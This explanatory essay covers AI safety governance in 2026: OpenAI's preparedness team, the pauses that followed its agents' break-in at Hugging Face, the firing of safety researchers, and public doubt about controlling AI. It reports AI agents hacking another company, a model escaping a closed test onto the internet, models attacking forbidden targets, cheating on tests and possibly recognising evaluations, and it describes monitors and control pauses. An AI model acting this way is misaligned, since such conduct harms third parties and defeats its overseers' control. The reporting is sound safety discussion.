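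METR's agreement that the risk is low is not an endorsement of the methods meant to keep stronger models safe, because a model can be low-risk simply because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. People who think present methods will fail would expect to see roughly this combination of low risk and weak evidence of good aims just before the danger starts. Supporters of the engineering case can point out that low risk today gives researchers time to improve their methods, and that outside reviewers found the weak points while mistakes would still do little harm.

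For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their check as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages from it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The main reason for thinking current models safe is that their abilities are limited, but AI companies are working hard to increase those abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to what the model could do. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research, although it still considered the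 risk of catastrophe from them low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Results that would favour each side

Experiments like these can't do much to settle Yampolskiy's claim, because it covers every possible method and every future system. They could do much more to settle Yudkowsky and Soares's dispute with the people who expect engineering to succeed.

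The most useful experiment would test the same method on successive models. Anthropic could give its next few generations of models the same advice training, and outsiders could write new tests for each one after its training ended. If misbehaviour stayed near 1% each time, the engineering case would be considerably stronger. If the benefit shrank with each generation, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares instead.

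Companies could also compare tests with real use. A model that cheats in 1% of tests and about 1% of its real work has probably learned not to cheat much. If the rate in tests kept falling while the rate in real work did not, models would probably be getting better at recognising tests. Vaid's experiments suggest that the comparison should include agents working in groups.

In a harder test, one team could train a model to have a secret goal, and another team, not told the goal, could try to find it. Repeated success with increasingly strong models would support the engineering case far more than a low cheating score would. *Returning to ARC* describes the result that pessimists expect, in which people at some point no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out, and different methods of preventing it might then all fail at around the same time.

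Reviews like METR's could also provide evidence. If reviewers one day concluded that a model could cause a catastrophe but was very unlikely to because of its training and safeguards, that would be the strongest result yet for people who think control is achievable. The pessimists would have the stronger case for stopping if reviewers found that a model had this ability and the evidence about its aims was no better than in 2026.

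## Whether safety staff can change what AI companies do

Finding out that a model is dangerous does little good unless its developer acts on it. At AI companies, safety staff mostly advise the executives who make the decisions. OpenAI provides the most evidence on how well this works, because it has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams and many of their members have left and described what they saw.

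### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in 2023 to judge whether its models could cause a catastrophe and to design safeguards. The team's first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That December, OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework, which sets out the protections a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities.

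In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the post for about eight months, then became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI, saying he had lost touch with hands-on work. Nothing suggests he left the post in protest. OpenAI said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that its Safety Advisory Group handled governance.

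OpenAI had apparently gone about nine months without a permanent head of preparedness when it advertised the post in December 2025. Rogelberg reported that the job offered $555,000 a year plus equity, and that Sam Altman warned applicants "this will be a stressful job". Gizmodo's *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’* said it sounded like "a hellish way to make a living", and Quartz asked whether the industry was "hiring someone to stand closer to the blast radius".

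The jokes reflected serious objections. Gizmodo pointed out that Altman had strongly implied revenue would rise from about $13 billion a year to $100 billion in under two years. The new head might have to ask for delays while Altman was pushing for sales. Quartz noted that the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. The head would run the tests and design the safeguards, but executives could still reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

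In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it".

| Head of Preparedness | In the post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to research on AI reasoning |
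| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Became an intern on a healthcare team, later head of recruiting |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 to summer 2026 | No longer head by mid-August |

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for the first version of its story and said that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head of the team.

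*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects, and that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. The two accounts differ mainly on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The arrangement resembles what OpenAI described in spring 2025, before it advertised for a head.

Dividing the work by subject has advantages, since a specialist in biological weapons may learn more from biologists than from hackers. But some dangers span several subjects. An agent that escapes from a test is a problem of both cybersecurity and alignment, and somebody has to notice when each team assumes that another is dealing with it. Jain might do this as head of safety. The head of safety also needs enough standing to tell executives to wait. That is hard to build in less than a year, and none of the three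 heads seems to have lasted longer than a year.

OpenAI has closed other teams with similar purposes. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had promoted the company's aim of making AI benefit everyone.

### Decisions that safety findings changed

The Preparedness Framework still affected OpenAI's plans after the reorganisation. On 7 August, about a week after the team ended according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI reached this conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of test results and expert assessments,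 according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI then paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating but judged that its safeguards were now good enough to release Astra, which it did that month.

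Safety staff's part in this decision is fairly clear. Evaluations produced a worrying result, and a rule written in advance determined what OpenAI had to do next. Without the evaluations, OpenAI might not have learned how well Astra could hack until customers had it. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders had to trust its judgement at each stage.

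An earlier pause had a different cause, the Hugging Face break-in. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

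The break-in forced that decision. After their agents had hacked another company, executives did not need a safety researcher to tell them that something was wrong. Safety staff probably had more influence over what to fix and which work could safely resume, though OpenAI has not published who argued for what.

OpenAI has given staff a new power to pause some training and tests of its stronger models. An automated monitor watches training and tests in which these models use tools, and it alerts the safety, security and research teams if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to prove first that the model is dangerous, which matters because early evidence is often unclear. OpenAI devotes substantial computing power to the monitoring, equal to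 roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

The delay also gave OpenAI time to test Astra in more depth. For one test, researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets that the model was not supposed to attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did. Most of that improvement probably came from alignment work already under way, since OpenAI credits several long-running projects. As with other tests, Astra may also have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

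These measures may not have been enough. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in *The Verge*, says that OpenAI halted training of its top models again from 20 September, after a model in a closed test environment reached the internet. That would be about three weeks after the large run restarted. Another pause suggests that the safeguards had failed again and that OpenAI was still willing to stop.

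Anthropic has made similar decisions. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers had to measure that ability before anyone could decide to restrict access. Anthropic's policy also requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant releases, although it doesn't show whether that officer changed anyone's mind about Mythos. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after staff searched old records and found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The suspension mainly affected the company's own testing.

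All of these decisions concerned hacking or unauthorised access. Such harm happens quickly, and victims can trace it to the company, so a careful executive with no interest in superintelligence might have made the same decisions. None of them required the company to give up a model permanently. They are good evidence that safety staff can win a delay of weeks when they have a clear result, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if staff wanted a delay of a year and had only a strong suspicion about a model's aims.

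### Why some safety staff leave

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had co-led the Superalignment team, which was meant to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. Obsolete cites a report that the team never received the computing power the company had promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike continued his research at Anthropic and now thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable.

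Other departures that year concerned what staff could say in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) that employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for such AI, also cited limits on publishing as a reason for leaving that October. OpenAI offered to support his later work but disbanded his team.

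Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. When the company updated its Preparedness Framework three months later, he said he was "overall happy" to see it but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because the company no longer promised to test versions of its models that developers had trained further in risky fields such as bioengineering. Asked around that time about a report that it had cut testing from months to days, OpenAI said its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". Adler could spot the missing promise from outside because OpenAI had published both versions of the framework, but he could no longer check how the company tested its models.

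Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in a different kind of protest, against the AI race itself. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger but stayed, writing that he believed the company was "trying its best". They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether someone with those fears does more good inside a company or outside it.

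### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

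Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes the researchers' different accounts of the firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not finish removing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

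In a joint letter, they denied leaking the concerns that *The Information* reported on 1 September about how well people could monitor Astra. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside auditors could see.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A person can have good motives and still break a reasonable rule, and a company may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Employees who don't know exactly what OpenAI thinks Korbak did wrong may decide it's safest to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing the rule it thinks he broke, with an example of what staff may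 share, even if it never discusses his case.

Outside evaluators with limited access to a company's records depend on employees who can tell them what else to request. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal cited reporting that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside audit and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can have more influence together than alone. In late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about a problem that no company's safety team can solve by itself. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow them all down at once.

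The statement asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, which would require ways to verify that a rival was keeping an agreement. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Company leaders signed it too, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. On why the companies didn't begin on their own, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

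Amodei's calls for a slowdown and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period followed in the autumn. By early December, Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI, and companies still had no shared system for pacing its development.

It is hard to tell how much the statement contributed to any of this. Amodei had signed it himself, so it can't simply have changed his mind, and the Hugging Face break-in, which had become public only a week before, may also have played a part. The statement's main effect may have been to show researchers at competing companies that hundreds of others shared their worry, so they could raise it at work with less fear of seeming eccentric.

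The signatories also made no threat. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, almost all the company's employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. Employees with rare skills can therefore force a company to change course, but they have not used that power on a similar scale to delay a model.

### What one safety job is worth

Suppose everyone working on AI safety together cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9%. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them in technical research. *Pacing the Frontier* has a similar number of signatures, but this is a coincidence, since many people who signed it don't work on safety.

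Dividing one percentage point among 1,100 people gives each an average share of 0.01 ÷ 1,100, or about 1 in 110,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that share corresponds to about 75,000 lives on average. The field has probably grown since 2025, and with 2,000 people and the same total effect, the average share would be 1 in 200,000.

The one percentage point is an assumption, because nobody can measure how much safety work has reduced the risk. If the true figure were a tenth as large, every share would be too. The average also doesn't show how much the next person to join would add.

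| Illustrative assumption about the next hire | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Adds as much as the average worker | Falls by 1 in 110,000 |
| Joins a field where each extra person adds less | Falls by about 1 in 220,000 |
| Takes a job that a candidate 90% as good would have done | Falls by about 1 in 1.1 million |
| Does average work and makes 20 colleagues 10% more effective | Falls by about 1 in 37,000 |
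| Does average work but helps a release that adds 1 in 50,000 to the risk | Rises by about 1 in 92,000 |

The second row assumes that the field's total effect grows with the square root of its size, so four times as many people achieve only twice as much. This could happen if earlier recruits took the most promising projects. The third row assumes that the other candidate, if not hired, would do nothing useful for safety. If that person took another safety job, the new hire would add more than the table shows.

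A hire can add much more than average by bringing a skill the team lacks. For example, if a team has plenty of people to write evaluations but nobody who can secure the test environment, one security engineer could make all its results more trustworthy. A Head of Preparedness could also have an effect far above or below the average, because that person influences decisions about all of a company's models.

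The last row covers the most uncomfortable possibility, which is that a researcher could do excellent work and still increase the risk if its main effect was to speed up the release of a dangerous model. Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell, and a persuasive safety report can reassure customers and regulators about a model that should not have been released yet. Nobody has reliable numbers for this effect, and the 1 in 50,000 in the table only illustrates how small it could be and still cancel out the benefit of a good career.

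How often executives act on warnings from safety staff matters as much as how many safety staff they hire. If a company acts on only half of the correct warnings, persuading it to act on all of them would double their value with no new hires.

### Whether the jobs give cover to a race

Some critics even think safety jobs help companies race to build AI. A company with a well-paid Head of Preparedness looks responsible, so politicians may feel less need to regulate it, and worried engineers may feel better about building its models. Quartz made a mild version of this criticism in 2025, writing that hiring a prominent Head of Preparedness was "at minimum" an attempt by OpenAI to look like a company that could handle the hard questions.

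The usual reply is that leaving safety jobs empty would be worse, and OpenAI's history supports this. The company kept releasing models during the months in 2025 when it apparently had no permanent Head of Preparedness. In April of that year it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. If nobody had tested Astra in 2026, OpenAI would have had no test result to trigger its own rules, and its commercial reasons to release the model would have been just as strong.

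That reply works well against one person refusing one job but less well against a large group refusing together, since a company could hardly train frontier models if most of its best researchers left. But the people who refuse would probably be the most worried, and companies could replace many of them with people who worry less. A mass refusal might therefore leave a company with fewer people willing to object, unless so many refused that the work had to stop.

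The cover argument is strongest where safety staff can neither stop anything nor tell outsiders what they have found. It is weaker at a company where a safety team can pause a training run within half an hour, but stronger again if its members fear losing their jobs for talking to an auditor. Within a few months, OpenAI seems to have made some changes that weaken the argument and others that strengthen it. Someone considering a safety job there could ask which records staff may show to METR, and when a safety team last delayed a release that executives wanted.

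## What public doubt does to the field

Some people who believe that nobody can control AI might decide that safety work is pointless and do something else. Others might be alarmed enough to apply for a safety job, donate money or write to their representatives. Whether public doubt increases or reduces the field's talent and support depends on which reaction is more common.

How people react may also depend on what they doubt. Someone who thinks control is impossible has little reason to train as a safety researcher but a good reason to campaign for a ban. Someone who thinks companies won't use the safety methods they have might go into law or politics.

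### Whether frightening messages make people give up

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI might do.

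| Change in average rating after headlines about existential risk | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

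The asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 points is the only result in the table that supports the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Apparently, most readers can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias or jobs.

Critics are often more concerned about officials than about ordinary readers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that these narratives appeal to powerful decision-makers and draw attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle how these narratives affect funding, expertise and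 regulators' attention. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose one issue, even if voters care about several.

Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern what people believe, not whether they give up. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to testing fatalism. Respondents who learned that campaigns were using AI to deceive voters were more likely to feel they had less personal control and to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Feeling powerless therefore doesn't have to make people passive, at least in their survey answers. Deceptive campaign adverts are also a much smaller and more familiar problem than superintelligence.

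Audiences can accept a very high risk and still want something done about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, 89 attendees gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. However, people who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own argument.

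People may find an argument that AI is risky less persuasive when they also hear objections to it. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance of doom before and after reading such an argument. In the first round, when counterarguments appeared below each argument, many more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. A one-sided message can therefore look more persuasive in an experiment than it would be in a public debate.

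Getting people to act is harder than worrying them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The reason may be fatalism, or people may find extinction too remote or too hard to believe.

Party politics may discourage action too. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If they are right, campaigners could lose support by tying control of AI to one party.

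The order of the points in a message may matter as well. The polling firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026, where participants used dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the case for safety rules that worked with all the groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and then to future catastrophes. Focus groups are good for finding a promising message but can't show how many people it would persuade.

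None of these experiments compared the behavior of people told that AI control is impossible with that of people told it is difficult but achievable. Social scientists planned a similar trial on climate change for spring 2026. One group would read that human psychology makes inaction inevitable, another would read about successful climate campaigns, and a third would read about something unrelated. All three would then answer questions about fatalism and their willingness to act.

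Even a clear result from that trial would be an imperfect guide to AI. Individuals can cut their own emissions a little, but hardly anyone can make a frontier model safer on their own. The climate text also blames human nature, while Yampolskiy's argument is about what any method could achieve. An AI version of the trial could offer participants a real action, such as signing up for a course or writing to a legislator, and count how many took it.

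### Who applies and who leaves

Applications to MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, grew almost fivefold in three years. It had 461 applicants in summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and about 2,200 for its summer 2026 cohort, to whom it made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). The share of applicants who got in fell from about one in seven to one in eighteen.

People clearly still apply despite public doubt, but these figures don't show that the doubt increased applications. The AI industry was booming over the same period, and some applicants may simply have wanted a good job in it. The summer 2026 applicants applied before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, so their numbers can't show how the alarm that followed affected recruitment. The figures also leave out people who never applied because they had decided the problem was hopeless. To find them, someone would have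 to survey machine learning graduates who went into other work and ask why.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them" in safety work. He contrasted this with earlier years, when the field mainly needed theorists and people who could start projects without guidance. But getting into the field is still hard. Pranjal Garg wrote in December, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, that he had been applying for short research posts, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far".

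When programmes turn away most applicants, it may do little harm if some people don't apply because they think the work is hopeless, since others will take the places. The loss would be serious if the people who gave up were unusually good or had skills the field lacked.

MATS reports that 80% of those who finished the fellowship before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but it doesn't say why the other 20% do something else. The best-known resignations from AI companies were mostly protests against the companies' conduct or the race between them. Leike, for example, left OpenAI and continued alignment research at Anthropic, so he evidently didn't think the research was futile.

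### Money and research goals

There is little evidence on funding. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, but one year doesn't show a trend, and the figure excludes companies' own spending. Staff numbers are indirect evidence of funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people in non-technical safety work, such as policy, has grown by about 30% a year, with faster growth from around 2023. ChatGPT had just drawn wide public attention to AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of public doubt from the effect of that attention.

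In theory, what funders pay for should depend on which doubt they share. A funder who thinks control is impossible would pay for campaigns to stop AI development, while one who thinks control will come too late might pay for research on verifying an international slowdown. How often funders reason this way is unknown.

New donors could change which work gets funded. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made it easier for its staff to turn their shares into donations. One critic in the effective altruism movement fears that such donors would favour research that assumes alignment is solvable and neglect activism against AI companies. Donors who had worked at Anthropic might well do so, but this is only a prediction.

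AI safety's share of accepted papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, by one count that used a language model to classify papers. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Most of the growth came from researchers without a known link to a safety organisation or funder, so interest has spread well beyond the people whose job is AI safety.

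Nobody has measured how much public opinion influences the topics researchers choose. In at least one case, scientific results and the pace of AI progress explain the choice more simply than public opinion does. Lindsey's team at Anthropic turned to more immediately useful work after models became harder to monitor. Public doubt could still affect research goals indirectly, for example by leading to a law that requires companies to prove they can shut a model down.

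### From a statement to a bill

Doubt about control has had its most visible effect on proposals for laws. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the prohibition should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and strong public support for the project. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

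Under the Statement's terms, doubt alone would keep the prohibition in force. Developers would have to convince scientists that they could control superintelligence, and the public would have to agree to their building it, while opponents would not have to show that it was uncontrollable. The wording also requires consensus that development "will be" safe, not just that it could be, so a scientist who trusted the methods but not the companies could reasonably refuse to agree.

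The Statement does not say how to measure either condition. Someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows. If 90% agreed, the remaining 10% might include the people who knew the most or the least about the dangers. Whoever ran the survey could also influence the result through the wording, as the polls on extinction show.

Senator Bernie Sanders took up the idea in Congress. In March 2026 he introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which cites the Statement in its opening text, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. The bill would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers, but it would not require scientific agreement to end the moratorium.

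On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as permanent, which makes it stricter than the Statement. Even unanimous agreement among scientists would not lift it unless Congress changed the law. A separate pause on advanced AI development would end once a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

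Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence much more broadly than most researchers do. Its definition covers any system that can, or with easy changes could, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence, and a prosecutor might argue that some current models already qualify. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

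A ban would still need people who know how to test and control AI. The new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of some, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Evaluators would have to find that ability before anyone could remove it, and alignment researchers would have to show that the removal had worked.

The Act had not become law by early December. When Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the Act had, but that he evidently saw an audience "hungry for much more aggressive policymaking on AI".

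AI's part in the November midterm elections is harder to judge. In one poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. But people can prefer that position and still vote on prices or immigration, and few voters in Jain's June poll put AI among their top issues. Interest rose sharply in September. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that a Blue Rose Research survey suggested AI gained more importance to the public in one week than over the previous year. Election results can't show how much of that interest lasted until people voted, because a vote for a candidate combines opinions on many subjects.

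### Making AI controllable or stopping it

The prospect of a ban divides people who agree about the danger. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, describes two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* One thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible, while the other doesn't want anyone to race towards it. In a post about Tegmark's essay, one member of the effective altruism movement concluded that most of the movement's money and influence was on the side of racing, and no longer identified as an effective altruist.

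Tegmark's labels favour his own side, since few safety researchers would say they want a race. The labels also leave out people who do control research and want a slowdown, such as Christiano. Yampolskiy fits neither label, because he wants a ban on superintelligence but has also asked for more safety research.

Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. He objects in part to conflicts of interest. Someone who owns shares in an AI company loses money if it stops, and someone with friends there may find it hard to call their work reckless.

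Joe Carlsmith had already discussed this problem when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The reader had a point, because turning down the shares would remove that incentive and Carlsmith could still do the job.

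Even a safety researcher who owns no shares in AI companies could object to the demand for a ban. In *Against doom and pause AI*, the blogger segyges argues that AI carries serious risks but is not different in kind from other dangerous sciences. On that view, campaigning for a complete ban distracts from measures that might work better, such as interpretability research, safety evaluations and rules for releasing models. But a ban campaign could also build support for more limited measures. Mandatory audits look moderate next to a bill with 20-year prison sentences, so a nervous legislator may find them easier to support. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

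Some people who don't believe in superintelligence still want to restrain AI companies. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport blames today's problems on companies' reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence and wants outsiders to intervene. He and Williams could support many of the same restrictions. They would disagree about what to do once companies behaved responsibly, because Newport would be content with a steadily improving industry that made useful products.

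The division may also reflect how long the field avoided ordinary politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement's founders tried to prevent disaster quietly, partly for fear that publicity would start a race. This left the public debate to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and "radicalized individuals". The founders' fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book warning about superintelligence partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

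### Whether the warnings are marketing

Other people doubt the danger itself and think AI companies may be exaggerating it. They suspect that a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is advertising it, or hoping for rules that keep out competitors. In the Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans suspected a marketing stunt.

Companies give people reasons for suspicion. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that Amodei worries about undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic. It also says that the company has watered down bills. These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic will always act on its warnings, but weaker evidence that Amodei doesn't believe them, because people often fail to act on sincere beliefs when doing so would hurt their interests.

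The claim that talk of extinction drives investment may also reverse cause and effect, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). ChatGPT made investors and the public more interested in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Investment and fear would then have risen together even if no company had used fear to sell anything.

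Coxon's resignation shows how differently people can interpret the same warning. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the companies, and that an organised network helped him publicise his exit. Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon reportedly left two months before his shares vested, and giving up that money makes a commercial motive unlikely. A publicity campaign, if there was one, would help explain why the post reached so many people, but it would not show whether the post was right.

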